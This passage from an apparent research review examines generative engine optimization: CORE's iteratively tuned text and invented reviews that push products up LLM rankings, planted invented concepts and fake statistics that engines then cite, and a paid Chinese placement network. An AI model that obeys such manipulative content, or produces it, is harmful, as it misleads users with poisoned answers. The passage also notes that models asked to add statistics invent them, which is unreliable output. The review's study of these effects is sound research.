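Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of products that used the same edit, from one in ten to all ten. The average gain shrank steadily towards zero. This has to happen with any measure of rank, since ten products cannot all move up. The GEO experiment had already shown a similar effect. When all five pages added citations to sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues took this as good news for small publishers, and it may be, but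 other pages lost the share that the fifth page gained.

### Text tuned to a particular list

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report far stronger effects. Their method, CORE, adds text to a product's description and revises that text based on the resulting ranking until the product rises. They tried to promote the last product in each list of ten Amazon results. Without the added text, these products never reached the model's top five. With the best version of the text, 91.4% reached the top five and 80.3% came first, on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

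Both CORE and C-SEO Bench give the model a fixed list, so skipping the search stage cannot explain why their results differ so much. The edits in C-SEO Bench are general improvements that a publisher makes once, without knowing the question or the competition. CORE's text is tailored to one question and nine known rivals, using repeated feedback from the model. CORE's target item also starts at the bottom of the list, so it can only rise, and some of the text is written as reviews by invented customers.

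On the live web, a manipulator would not know which nine rivals to beat, because the list may be quite different an hour later. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent the same questions to the model behind ChatGPT twice in one day, with web search switched on. The pages it cited the second time overlapped with the first set by only 15%.

Several of the researchers behind CORE have since tested it on real web pages. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, one original and five rewritten by different GEO methods. All six listed the same specifications, with prices within 0.2% of a base price. They gave the pages' addresses to three engines and asked for a ranking. CORE's version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected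 by chance.

Current engines are therefore still open to this kind of influence when they read a page. But wording could easily change the ranking in this test, because the products were otherwise almost identical and the engines did not have to find them. Reversing the order of the addresses changed CORE's success rate on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%. The effect also did not hold for every model, since Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions as plain text, usually put CORE's version last.

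Kong and colleagues also checked whether the numbers in the rewritten descriptions matched the specifications. Their checker flagged all 80 descriptions from the "add statistics" edit. If a publisher has no new measurements and asks a language model to add statistics, the model will probably invent them.

### What gets a page found

Chen and Koudas studied the search stage that these laboratory tests leave out. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, most of them about home internet in the United States, and then replayed the questions to see what the engines searched for. ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited only pages that its own search had returned. Of the pages ranked first in that search, it cited 44%, compared with 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

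In the same study, how often and how high ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations among pages on the same website. Fourteen features of the pages, such as length, headings and tables, explained 2.8%. Retrieval is a step toward citation, so it should be the better predictor. The low figure for page features is more surprising, because GEO firms sell advice about these features.

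Much of that advice may come from comparing pages on different websites. In one such comparison, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18% more citations, but the advantage disappeared among pages on the same website. Websites that engines cite often also tend to have such blocks, so the difference across websites reflects the websites' popularity rather than an effect of the block.

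Within a site, a title that matched people's questions better by one standard deviation was associated with 14% more citations, and a better-matching paragraph with about 15% more. These are correlations, and the researchers tested small models through programming interfaces, so consumer products may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that ErgoChair's headline about back pain does more to get it cited than formatting does.

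### Inventions on the live web

The most direct way to measure an author's influence is to publish something that exists nowhere else and see whether it turns up in answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, did this with ten engines in April 2026. They wrote about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. They posted an article on each topic to nine public platforms that engines often cite, and planted distinctive phrases or numbers that they could recognize later.

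Within seven days, eight of the ten engines had cited the posts about the concept. Only three cited the posts about the product, and three cited the opinion. The planted details spread less than the citations did:

| Topic | Engines that cited the posts | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
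| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The two right-hand columns start from the day an engine first cited a post, so they leave out the engines that never did. Over the whole week, 17.5% of all answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

An engine that searches for an invented term will find only the pages written to introduce it. The product was just as new, but Liu and colleagues asked the engines to compare products and recommend one, which probably brought in pages about real products. They note that the topics differed in several ways at once, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They also tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, with only three posts each. Nine of the ten reached at least one engine, and a typical topic reached about half the engines.

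The platform where a post appeared made a large difference. In all five matched comparisons, the article on a platform that engines often cite showed up before its counterpart on a platform they rarely cite. A self-hosted WordPress site received no citations in a week, even after 40 posts. An author's influence therefore depends heavily on access to platforms that engines already cite, and GEO firms sell that access.

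False medical information has entered AI answers in much the same way. In 2024, a researcher posted two fake preprints about a disease she had invented. ThePrint reports that Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating the disease as real within weeks, although one of the preprints stated that it was all made up. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some scientists cited the preprints too.

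*Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a larger experiment from inside the GEO industry. It used a new website with 50,000 invented statistics, which GPT-4.1 generated in a day for about $30. Google soon dropped almost all of the pages from its index, but ChatGPT kept reading them and sent the site more than 10,000 visits in seven months. More than 330 other domains linked to the site, including those of Shopify and DHL, and its numbers appeared in an academic paper and a bank's investment research.

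Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking visibility in AI answers and has a commercial reason to advertise a result like this. The experiment had no comparison site, and publicity about it may have brought in some of the links. The site's 50,000 pages also received only 10,000 visits, or one for every five pages. But the site claimed to cover 200 countries, and it may have been the only source with a figure for many narrow questions. That could also explain why it succeeded where the 40 WordPress posts failed, although it had months rather than a week.

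### What engines favour by default

Engines also have preferences that affect a page before anyone tries to optimize it. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, compared the sources of Google's AI Overviews with the top ordinary results, covering about ten thousand websites. AI Overviews tended to cite text with lower perplexity, which means that a language model finds it easier to predict:

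perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) before seeing it. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The cited pages also resembled one another more than the top ordinary results did, while perplexity had little effect on ordinary rankings.

To check whether Google had built this preference in deliberately, Ma and colleagues gave web pages directly to Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, and found the same pattern. They suggest that a model that writes by choosing probable words tends to draw on sources that already use those words.

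Authors can have a language model polish their pages. When Ma and colleagues polished every source this way, Gemini cited more websites and its answers contained more varied information, although one might expect polishing to make all pages, and then all answers, sound alike. Polishing may have made unusual pages easier for the model to use. This is compatible with the vanishing gains in C-SEO Bench, because more pages can be cited even when they cannot all move up the ranking.

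A page's author can do much less about the model's existing associations with a brand name. Chen and Koudas gave models descriptions of five products, with the brand names shown or hidden. On questions about fibre internet, showing the name Spectrum, a cable company, lowered its product's chance of reaching the top three by 33 percentage points with ChatGPT's model. Showing the name Google Fiber raised its product's chance by 12 points. In another version, they stated in the prompt that the names were random and meant nothing, but the same description still made the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

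Well-known brands have an advantage at the search stage too. ChatGPT included a brand in its own searches 67% of the time if the model would have recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise. When it named a brand that the user had not mentioned, no cited page supported the mention 46% of the time. New companies are at a disadvantage. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about what to buy.

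### Where a single page matters most

Chen and Koudas also looked at a much smaller market, software that helps architecture and construction firms write proposals. ChatGPT's model had little information about the vendors. The odds that an answer would name a vendor were about 40 times higher if it cited an independent page that named that vendor. For home internet, where the model already had information about the big brands, the odds were about four times higher. Neither figure proves that the page caused the mention, but the difference is consistent with the results for the invented topics.

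ErgoChair therefore has little control over the answer to "What is the best office chair?" The model's training data covers famous brands, the search returns plenty of other pages, and rivals can easily copy any edit that works. ErgoChair has a much better chance of influencing the answer to a narrower question, such as which chair suits a very tall person with a low desk. There may be only two or three relevant pages, and a clear paragraph on a site the engine already cites could supply most of the answer.

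Publishing more pages earns more citations, but with diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles about each of several invented topics on the same platform, the topic with one article received 24 citations and the topic with 20 received 128. On a niche question, one article may be enough. The article does not have to be true either, because other pages are unlikely to contradict a false claim about an obscure product.

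## Do AI answers change what gets published?

A publisher with the right page on the right site can sometimes change an AI answer, but that ability alone does not change what gets published. Most publishers may never try, and those who do may only be repeating what they already did for ordinary search. In performative prediction, D(θ) is the data that appear once people have reacted to a model, so the question is whether D(θ) differs from the data that would have appeared anyway.

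### What would count as proof

Nobody can observe a 2026 web without AI answers, so researchers have to infer what it would have looked like. Convincing evidence would show content changing after the engines change, in the direction that engines reward, and by more than comparable content. The last condition calls for a "difference-in-differences":

effect = (change in exposed pages) − (change in comparison pages).

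Suppose, with invented numbers, that listicles rise from 20% to 50% of the pages about chairs that answer engines can read, and from 20% to 35% of those that block answer engines. The estimated effect of answer engines is the difference between the two increases, 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. This estimate assumes the two groups would have changed equally if answer engines did not exist, and it is too low if publishers that block answer engines copy those that don't.

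It is unclear which changes make engines more likely to cite a page. Among pages on the same website, Chen and Koudas linked citations to matching people's questions, but not to summary boxes or page speed. More question-like titles would therefore fit what engines tend to cite. If summary boxes became much more common, that would show only what publishers believe about engines, although AI answers would still have caused the change.

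### A paid network on Chinese platforms

The most detailed evidence about publishers comes from China. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a commercial operation that writes promotional articles for paying clients and posts them through accounts it controls. The paper calls each article a placement. The accounts are on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, owned by the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, owned by Baidu's rival Qihoo 360.

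The accounts hide their connection, so the researchers first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then used software to extract the brands promoted in those accounts' other articles and search the platforms for more accounts with the same brands in their titles. They counted an account as part of the network if its last article dated from 2025 or later and it showed at least one sign of coordination: it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Each new account could supply more brands to search for.

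This process found 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected the articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 inferred placements. They estimate that they found about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach.

Their validation is only weak support for the rule. An annotator checked 72 accounts and found that 65 belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have had a precision of 90.3%. Their rule's precision, the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network, was 92.3%, and it wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. The count of placements is also rough, because only 11% of them name an identified client in the title. Software inferred the rest, mostly from the wording of titles, and an annotator agreed with 89% of a sample of 153 labels.

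The evidence of coordination is much stronger. The study found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five identical titles. The second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first, whereas the typical gap would have been 282 days if the copies had come out on random dates from the same client's campaign.

### The move to listicles

Listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025 on the core Bilibili accounts, which exclude those that mainly publish car makers' press releases. Over the same period, Chinese AI assistants began to search the web and Baidu put AI overviews above its results. The wording of listicle titles had been changing for longer:

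| Feature of the title | Listicles, 2021 | Listicles, 2026 | Same accounts' non-promotional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top N" ranking | 50% | 63% | 3% |
| Year | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Repeated search keyword | 26% | 50% | 13% |
| Superlative | 5% | 27% | 2% |
| Type of buyer or condition | 2% | 16% | 3% |
| Price | 14% | 9% | 7% |

Keywords and types of buyer help a title match a question, so these changes are the kind that engines reward. Mentions of price, which might tempt a human shopper, became rarer. The right-hand column is a poor comparison group, though, because it is mostly reposted news and company announcements, which are unlikely to be written to answer a buyer's question whatever the engines do.

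Most of the change came from new accounts. Accounts that began in 2025 published half of that year's placements, and 79% of their placements were listicles. Among the 211 accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share of listicles rose only from 7% to 10%. In strategic classification, existing participants usually change their features, but this network changed mainly because new participants joined. D(θ) covers both cases. An experiment that followed only existing publishers would have missed most of the shift.

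Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median one on Bilibili has 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets the researchers found. The articles must therefore reach their audience some other way, which could be through ordinary search results or AI answers.

### Whether the articles reach answers

Tang and colleagues also put buyers' questions to nine answer engines in October 2026. For nine product questions, the engines cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of them. Including apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that names the client, even genuine coverage, raises it to 20%. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share, at 18% by the strictest count. ChatGPT cited no page by a known network account. The questions covered subjects that the network had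 targeted, so the network's share of all citations is presumably much lower.

One client is a bicycle brand that 188 accounts had promoted in 1,185 articles. Many of the articles described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, with the client as king. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

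In a second test, with 14 other clients and eight engines, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named the leading brand in its category. With only 14 questions, that difference is not statistically significant. The engines named clients often, but some clients have genuine coverage, and nobody knows how often the engines would have named them without the placements.

Clients with more placements were no more likely to appear in answers. The rank correlation was −0.26 among the 14 clients (p = 0.37) and almost exactly zero in a separate test of 40. This counts against the idea that quantity alone works. It does not rule out that a single article can have an effect, because one may be enough on an obscure question and vendors may publish more for brands that don't appear in answers.

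AI answers could have led clients to buy the placements whether or not the placements work, since clients pay for what they believe will work. The vendors also use the method themselves, and 264 of the core accounts have published articles advertising GEO services since 2025. When the researchers asked the engines to recommend a GEO vendor, 21 of 25 answers named one that the network promotes.

### What happened after the network's methods were on television

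In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimization (GEO) service getting major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The program used ranked lists as its example. After the broadcast, rankings became less common in titles on the core Bilibili accounts, falling from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall.

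The bicycle campaign reacted later. It published mostly rankings until August, but in the first days of September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Most of these were news items, buying guides, or "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. China's internet regulator had just published a bulletin that named malicious GEO as a form of data poisoning.

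Tang and colleagues warn that these are only associations in time. We can't tell from titles alone whether vendors were trying to evade attention or clients wanted to buy something different. If the vendors were reacting, it may have been to television and the regulator rather than to the engines. But the bicycle campaign does show that a network can replace its usual format within days, mostly through accounts it already has.

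### How many search results look optimized

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of GEO in ordinary search results. They used 1,000 queries from real users and the links that Grossman and colleagues had collected for those queries from Google Search and Gemini. In late July 2026 they obtained usable text from 10,095 of the 13,985 linked pages. A classifier then judged from the text alone whether somebody had edited each page for answer engines. It flagged 898 pages (8.90%), including 11 of the 54 Amazon pages, but none of the 613 English Wikipedia pages.

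A classifier makes mistakes, so the share of pages it flags can differ from the share that publishers optimized. If p is the true share, then

flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate,

where recall is the proportion of optimized pages that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of other pages that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives

p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

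In one of the paper's tests, the classifier caught 88.97% of 281 optimized pages and wrongly flagged three of 281 others, or 1.07%. Correcting the flagged share of 8.90% for those error rates gives an estimated optimized share of (8.90 − 1.07) / (88.97 − 1.07) = 8.9%, the same figure, because the missed pages and the false alarms happen to cancel out.

But the 281 clean pages all dated from before October 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have written any of them. Another test included some clean pages that AI had written without any GEO aim. The scores that Chu and colleagues report for that test imply a recall of 91.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.4%, which would lower p to 5.1%. The classifier partly confuses AI writing with GEO, since its false-positive rate was 11.7% for AI-written pages and only about 0.8% for pages that people had originally written.

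This matters most for the trend. Among pages that declare when their publisher last modified them, the classifier flagged 7.02% of those from 2024, 12.80% from 2025 and 16.36% from 2026. The following table applies the formula under different assumptions about how many of the pages without GEO are AI-written:

| Last modified | Flagged | True share if none are AI-written | True share if half are | True share if all are |
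|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.02% | 6.8% | 0.9% | impossible |
| 2025 | 12.80% | 13.2% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | 16.36% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 5.9% |

"Impossible" means that false alarms alone would have exceeded the number of flagged pages. If the AI-written share of clean pages grew from none in 2024 to half in 2026, the share of optimized pages would have risen from 6.8% to 11.8%, about half the increase that appears if nobody used AI to write. The trend disappears only if AI wrote less than a tenth of the clean pages in 2024 and all of them in 2026. So AI writing can explain part of the trend but probably not all of it, if the test's error rates hold on the live web. The 11.7% is based on only 120 pages, so it could easily be off by several points.

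*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) reports that 9.96% of 10,232 websites from Bing results for how-to queries were mostly AI-written. If the same share applied to the clean pages modified in 2025, the estimate for that year would be 12.1%, close to the raw figure. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that AI-assisted writing in press releases, job postings and consumer complaints surged after ChatGPT's release and leveled off by late 2023. That would make AI writing a poor explanation for a rise after 2024, but it may only appear to have leveled off because newer AI text is harder to detect.

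The dates are a more basic problem, because only 19.57% of the pages have a usable modification date, and that date does not show when anyone applied GEO. A page that its publisher optimized in 2024 and edited in 2026 counts towards 2026. Pages dated 2024 have not changed for about two years, and such pages probably have less commercial value. All the pages come from a single snapshot, so the data cannot show how any page changed over time. Chu and colleagues therefore call the increase a descriptive trend and do not treat it as evidence that more publishers are adopting GEO.

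### Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, come closer to a proper before-and-after comparison. They studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, of which 1.06 million predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each product. They then trained a smaller model to predict these decisions from the listing's text, and another to predict them without it. The information in a listing, in bits, is

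log₂(probability of the actual decision with the text) − log₂(probability without the text).

The researchers balanced the data so that a guess made without the text has a 50% chance of being right. A listing whose text raises that chance to 80% carries 0.68 bits, and one whose text makes the answer certain carries 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits. Later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the possible increase, which is roughly like raising the chance of a correct guess from 78% to 86%.

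The timing partly fits a response to AI. The measure showed no upward trend before ChatGPT's release, jumped in the following half-year, fell back, and climbed again after October 2024, when ChatGPT Search became able to read live listings. The comparisons also support this explanation. Drug descriptions, which have to follow standard templates, showed no shift. When GPT-5-mini reworded old listings without changing the facts, the measure rose by only 0.019. Electronics changed more than the average category, while art, books and music, where buyers may object to AI, hardly changed. In a survey, people found the newer listings about as informative for their own choices as the older ones.

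A higher score need not mean that a seller has moved in the direction engines reward, because the measure rises when an AI's decision becomes easier to predict, even if that decision is a rejection. The word "junk" raised it, for example. The theory also does not easily explain the first jump, because ChatGPT could not read live listings at the time and sellers had little to gain from writing for it. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that the score later fell because sellers gave up when their efforts brought no reward, but their data do not measure what sellers intended.

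The jump may also have happened because AI made listings easier to write. Rewording old listings does not test what happens when a seller asks ChatGPT to write a new one, perhaps with more product details. A commercial detector classified fewer than 4% of the later listings as mostly AI-written, which makes this explanation less likely. The study also lacks a close comparison group, because regulated drug descriptions cannot show how shop listings would have changed without AI. It does not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

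### Newspapers that moved the other way

Publishers can also respond to AI by making pages it cannot easily replace. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared 30 newspaper websites with 100 large retail sites before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the retailers, the newspapers increased interactive elements such as buttons and forms by 68% and advertising technology by about 50%. It found no sign that newspapers were publishing more text.

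They suggest that newspapers were moving towards formats that language models find hard to reproduce. If so, AI changed what newspapers published, but not in the direction that engines reward. This kind of reaction would not meet the second condition for proof, although it is just as performative as a surge in listicles.

Retailers had their own reasons to react to ChatGPT, so a difference between them and newspapers does not isolate what newspapers did. Counting page elements also does not measure how articles are worded. The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so it mostly covers reactions to chatbots rather than to AI answers in search.

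### Promotion on Reddit

In June 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported on r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that firms selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were secretly posting there so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote. AEO stands for "answer engine optimization", another name for GEO.

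The moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and, according to TechSpot, limited discussion to weekly threads. As a result, even users with honest questions about peptides could no longer start a post about them. If the moderators were right about the companies, AI answers affected what the forum published in two ways, by giving companies a reason to promote their products there and by leading the moderators to restrict posts in response.

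Moderators know their forum well, but they still have to guess why a stranger posts. PPC Land reports that interest in peptides had grown sharply, which gave the moderators a second reason to act and means that some of the extra posts would have appeared without any AI engine. The case is good evidence that people who run communities now see promotion aimed at AI engines as a problem, but it cannot show how much of the promotion was new.

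### Other explanations

Ordinary search optimization could explain much of the style. Half of the Chinese network's listicle titles already contained a "top N" ranking in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a title that matches a buyer's question also helps in conventional search results. Search optimization does not as easily explain why listicles took over in 2025, or why vendors now advertise their articles as a way to appear in AI answers. The motives of ranking in search and appearing in AI answers may be impossible to separate fully.

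Cheap AI writing is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it arrived at about the same time as AI answers. In the earlier game between two chair makers, switching to a listicle brought 0.3 more exposure and cost 0.1. Neither maker would have published a listicle at a cost of 0.4, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 would produce two listicles even if the engine never changed. But cheaper writing should make every kind of promotional article more common, and in the Chinese network press releases lost ground while listicles grew. That points to a change in what clients wanted, or in what vendors thought would sell.

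On Baijiahao, which is run by a different company from Bilibili, the share of listicles in 20 accounts with longer histories rose from 8% in the years up to 2023 to 75% in 2026. This makes it less likely that a change specific to Bilibili pushed vendors towards new accounts or formats, although the 8% figure comes from at most six accounts, because the rest did not exist before 2024.

The data probably exaggerate the growth of the Chinese network, because Tang and colleagues could see only accounts that still existed in 2026 and excluded any that stopped before 2025. Many accounts last only a season or two. If the missing accounts from 2024 also favored listicles, the true share for that year was above 16% and the rise to 57% was less steep.

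Archived copies of the web could fix this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses 71 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026. Researchers could search the same archive for signs of GEO and see pages as they stood in 2024, including pages that have since disappeared. The snapshot dates would also substitute for the modification dates that most publishers leave out.

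The evidence for a performative shift is therefore strong for paid product promotion, moderate for shop listings and weak for the web as a whole. Tang and colleagues bought articles from a vendor that sells influence over AI answers, so at least some pages exist because of those answers. Nobody has shown all three conditions together for a large group of publishers, and none of these studies estimates ε, the sensitivity that determines whether retraining settles. A better test would use an AI feature that reached some countries or topics before others, and compare archived pages from the early and late groups before and after the launch.

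## Does competition for rank in a list of links reach an equilibrium?

Some publishers now write for answer engines, so it matters whether they ever stop rewriting their pages. Researchers first studied this question for ordinary search, where publishers compete for places in a list of links. The models of answer engines build on that work.

### The best order for pages that never change

Most search methods follow the probability ranking principle, under which an engine lists pages in order of their estimated probability of being relevant to the query. If one page would satisfy 80% of the people who type a query and another would satisfy 50%, putting the weaker page first makes people search for longer. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. He thought its main problem was that the engine scores each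 page independently of the rest, although a second page that repeats the first adds little.

The principle also treats the pages as fixed. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models publishers who choose what to write with the ranking in mind. In the model, people read only the top result, and a publisher's payoff is the benefit its page gives its readers. Suppose two-thirds of chair queries are about back pain and one-third are about chairs for tall people. Two publishers have one page each. If both write about back pain, they share those readers and each gets 1/3. Switching to chairs for tall people would also bring 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch, and a third of searchers find nothing useful.

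The "price of anarchy" measures this kind of loss as the best possible total benefit divided by the total benefit in the worst equilibrium, which here is 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that this ratio never exceeds 1.5 under the probability ranking principle with two equally skilled publishers and one topic per page. No other ranking rule can guarantee a lower ratio, so the principle is still the best choice in this simple case.

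The principle stops being the best choice when a page can cover both topics. Suppose a two-topic page gives its readers 90% of the benefit of a dedicated page. Under the principle, a dedicated page always outranks it for back-pain queries, so the two-topic page earns only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 and both publishers stick to back pain. Ben Basat and colleagues propose a rule that sometimes ranks the two-topic page first for those queries, about 29% of the time in this example. The two-topic page then earns 0.47 against a dedicated one. Even in the worst equilibrium, searchers get 91% of the best possible benefit, up from 67%. An engine can therefore serve people better in the long run by occasionally showing them a slightly worse page.

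Unequal skill causes a similar problem. Suppose both topics are equally popular, and one publisher writes superbly about either, while its rival writes almost as well about back pain but knows nothing about tall people. The stronger publisher may choose back pain, win every reader there and leave nobody writing for tall people. In cases like this, the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2. If the engine instead chooses at random between pages of similar quality, the stronger publisher can expect only half the back-pain readers and does better by writing for tall people. For two publishers, a rule of this kind keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.683.

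### The publishers' game

Real publishers also adjust their pages by degrees, and most have something they would rather say. The publishers' game of Madmon and colleagues includes both features. Each page is a point in a space where similar pages lie close together, and the query is a point in the same space. Each publisher has an initial document, the page it would publish if rankings did not matter. Its payoff is

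payoff = exposure − λ × (distance between its page and its initial document),

where exposure is the probability of ranking first and λ sets the cost of drifting away from the initial document. Publishers know the ranking rule and the query. The query also stays where it is, whereas an AI answer moves when the pages do.

The numbers in this example are invented. Pages lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the query, "best office chair", is at 1. A design blog's initial document, an essay on the history of chairs, is at 0. ErgoChair's initial document, a plain product page, is at 0.4. Each publisher loses 0.6 times the squared distance its page drifts from its initial document.

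Suppose the engine follows the probability ranking principle and gives all the exposure to the page closest to 1, splitting it equally if there is a tie. No pair of pages is then a pure Nash equilibrium:

- **One page leads, and it is not its owner's initial document.** The owner can move it slightly towards the initial document, keep first place and pay less.
- **ErgoChair leads with its initial document at 0.4.** The blog gets no exposure. By moving to 0.41, it gets all of it at a cost of 0.10. (The blog cannot lead from 0, because no page can be farther from the query.)
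- **The pages tie somewhere short of 1.** Each gets half the exposure, and either can get all of it by moving slightly closer.
- **The pages tie at 1.** The blog gets 0.5 but pays 0.6 for drifting, so it would do better to return to 0.

If each publisher always overtakes the other by 0.01, they climb from 0.4 to 1. ErgoChair reaches 1 first, and the blog gives up and goes back to its essay. With no competition left, ErgoChair goes back to its plain product page. The blog then moves to 0.41, and the cycle starts again.

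The outcome depends on λ, which sets the penalty for drifting from the initial document. If λ were 0.5 or less, staying at 1 would be worthwhile for the blog, and both publishers would settle there. If λ were 6.25 or more, overtaking ErgoChair would never be worthwhile for the blog, and both would keep their initial documents. Between those values there is no equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues similarly prove that when two publishers both start at the point farthest from the query, no pure equilibrium exists if λ is above 1/2.

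Publishers could also choose their pages at random and, with the right probabilities, might reach what game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues look for pure equilibria because under a mixed one nobody can predict what the web will contain.

### Smoother ranking rules

The race happens because a tiny edit can win all the exposure. Madmon and colleagues therefore studied rules that shift exposure gradually. With two publishers, their linear rule gives each one

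exposure = 1/2 + 1/2 × (rival's squared distance from the query − own squared distance).

An engine cannot show a fraction of a top link, but it can put a page first in that fraction of searches.

Under this rule, the rival's page changes how much exposure a publisher gets but not which page is best for it. A publisher with initial document x₀ simply chooses the page x that minimizes

(1 − x)²/2 + 0.6(x − x₀)².

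The minimum is at x = (1 + 1.2x₀)/2.2, which puts the blog at 0.45 and ErgoChair at 0.67. Their shares of the exposure are about 0.40 and 0.60. Each publisher can find its best page without knowing anything about the other.

The linear rule also produces a potential game, meaning that when a publisher makes a change that raises its payoff, a single function shared by all publishers rises by the same amount. Here that function is minus the sum of the two publishers' versions of the expression above. The function has a maximum, so publishers must eventually stop making changes if each change has to raise the publisher's payoff by at least some fixed amount, however small. Madmon and colleagues prove this for any number of publishers.

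But the linear rule weakens as more publishers join. With n publishers, no page can get more than 2/n of the exposure, since a steeper rule would give some pages a negative share. With ten publishers, even a perfect page could come first in at most 20% of searches. Publishers also have less reason to write for the query. When λ is 0.6, each publisher moves 45% of the way from its initial document to the query if there are two publishers, but only 14% if there are ten.

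A softmax rule avoids this limit by making exposure proportional to e^(−β × distance), where distance is measured between the page and the query. The closest page gets almost all the exposure when β is large, and the exposure spreads out as β shrinks. Softmax does not produce a potential game. Madmon and colleagues found a case in which two publishers can repeat a cycle of four small edits forever, with each edit improving the payoff of the publisher who makes it.

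The next table compares the three rules in the illustration. Relevance is 1 minus the squared distance between the top page and the query, averaged over searches.

| Rule | Where the pages end up | Relevance for searchers | Publishers' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest page takes all | endless race | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.67 and 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Linear | 0.45 and 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

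Searchers do worse under the stable linear rule than under the endless race, which repeatedly drives pages close to the query even though publishers retreat each time. Softmax is best for searchers because it keeps most of the pressure to be relevant without making publishers give up and start again. The linear rule suits publishers because they can stay closer to what they wanted to write.

Simulations by Madmon and colleagues show the same pattern. They ran 500 contests between two publishers for each value of λ they tested, with random queries and initial documents. All contests under the linear and softmax rules settled, but most never did under the winner-takes-all rule, which gives everything to the closest page. With β at 5 or 10, softmax gave searchers more relevant results than winner-takes-all did, but gave publishers a lower payoff. Unlike real publishers, the simulated ones knew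 exactly what the query was and how the engine ranked pages.

### When winner-takes-all does settle

Rewriting can stop even under winner-takes-all ranking. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) prove this for a game in which each author chooses one topic from a fixed list. Each author's quality on each topic is also fixed, and the best page on a topic gets all its readers. Better-response dynamics in this game always reach a pure Nash equilibrium, whether authors want to be seen or clicked, even though it is not a potential game in the exact sense used above.

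In the proof, an author who is alone at the top of the most popular topic has no reason to leave, because no other topic has more readers. The best quality available on that topic can therefore never fall. The same argument then applies to the next most popular topic, and so on. A cycle would require any quality that rose to fall again, so it could only involve authors of equal quality moving between topics, which Ben-Porat and colleagues also rule out.

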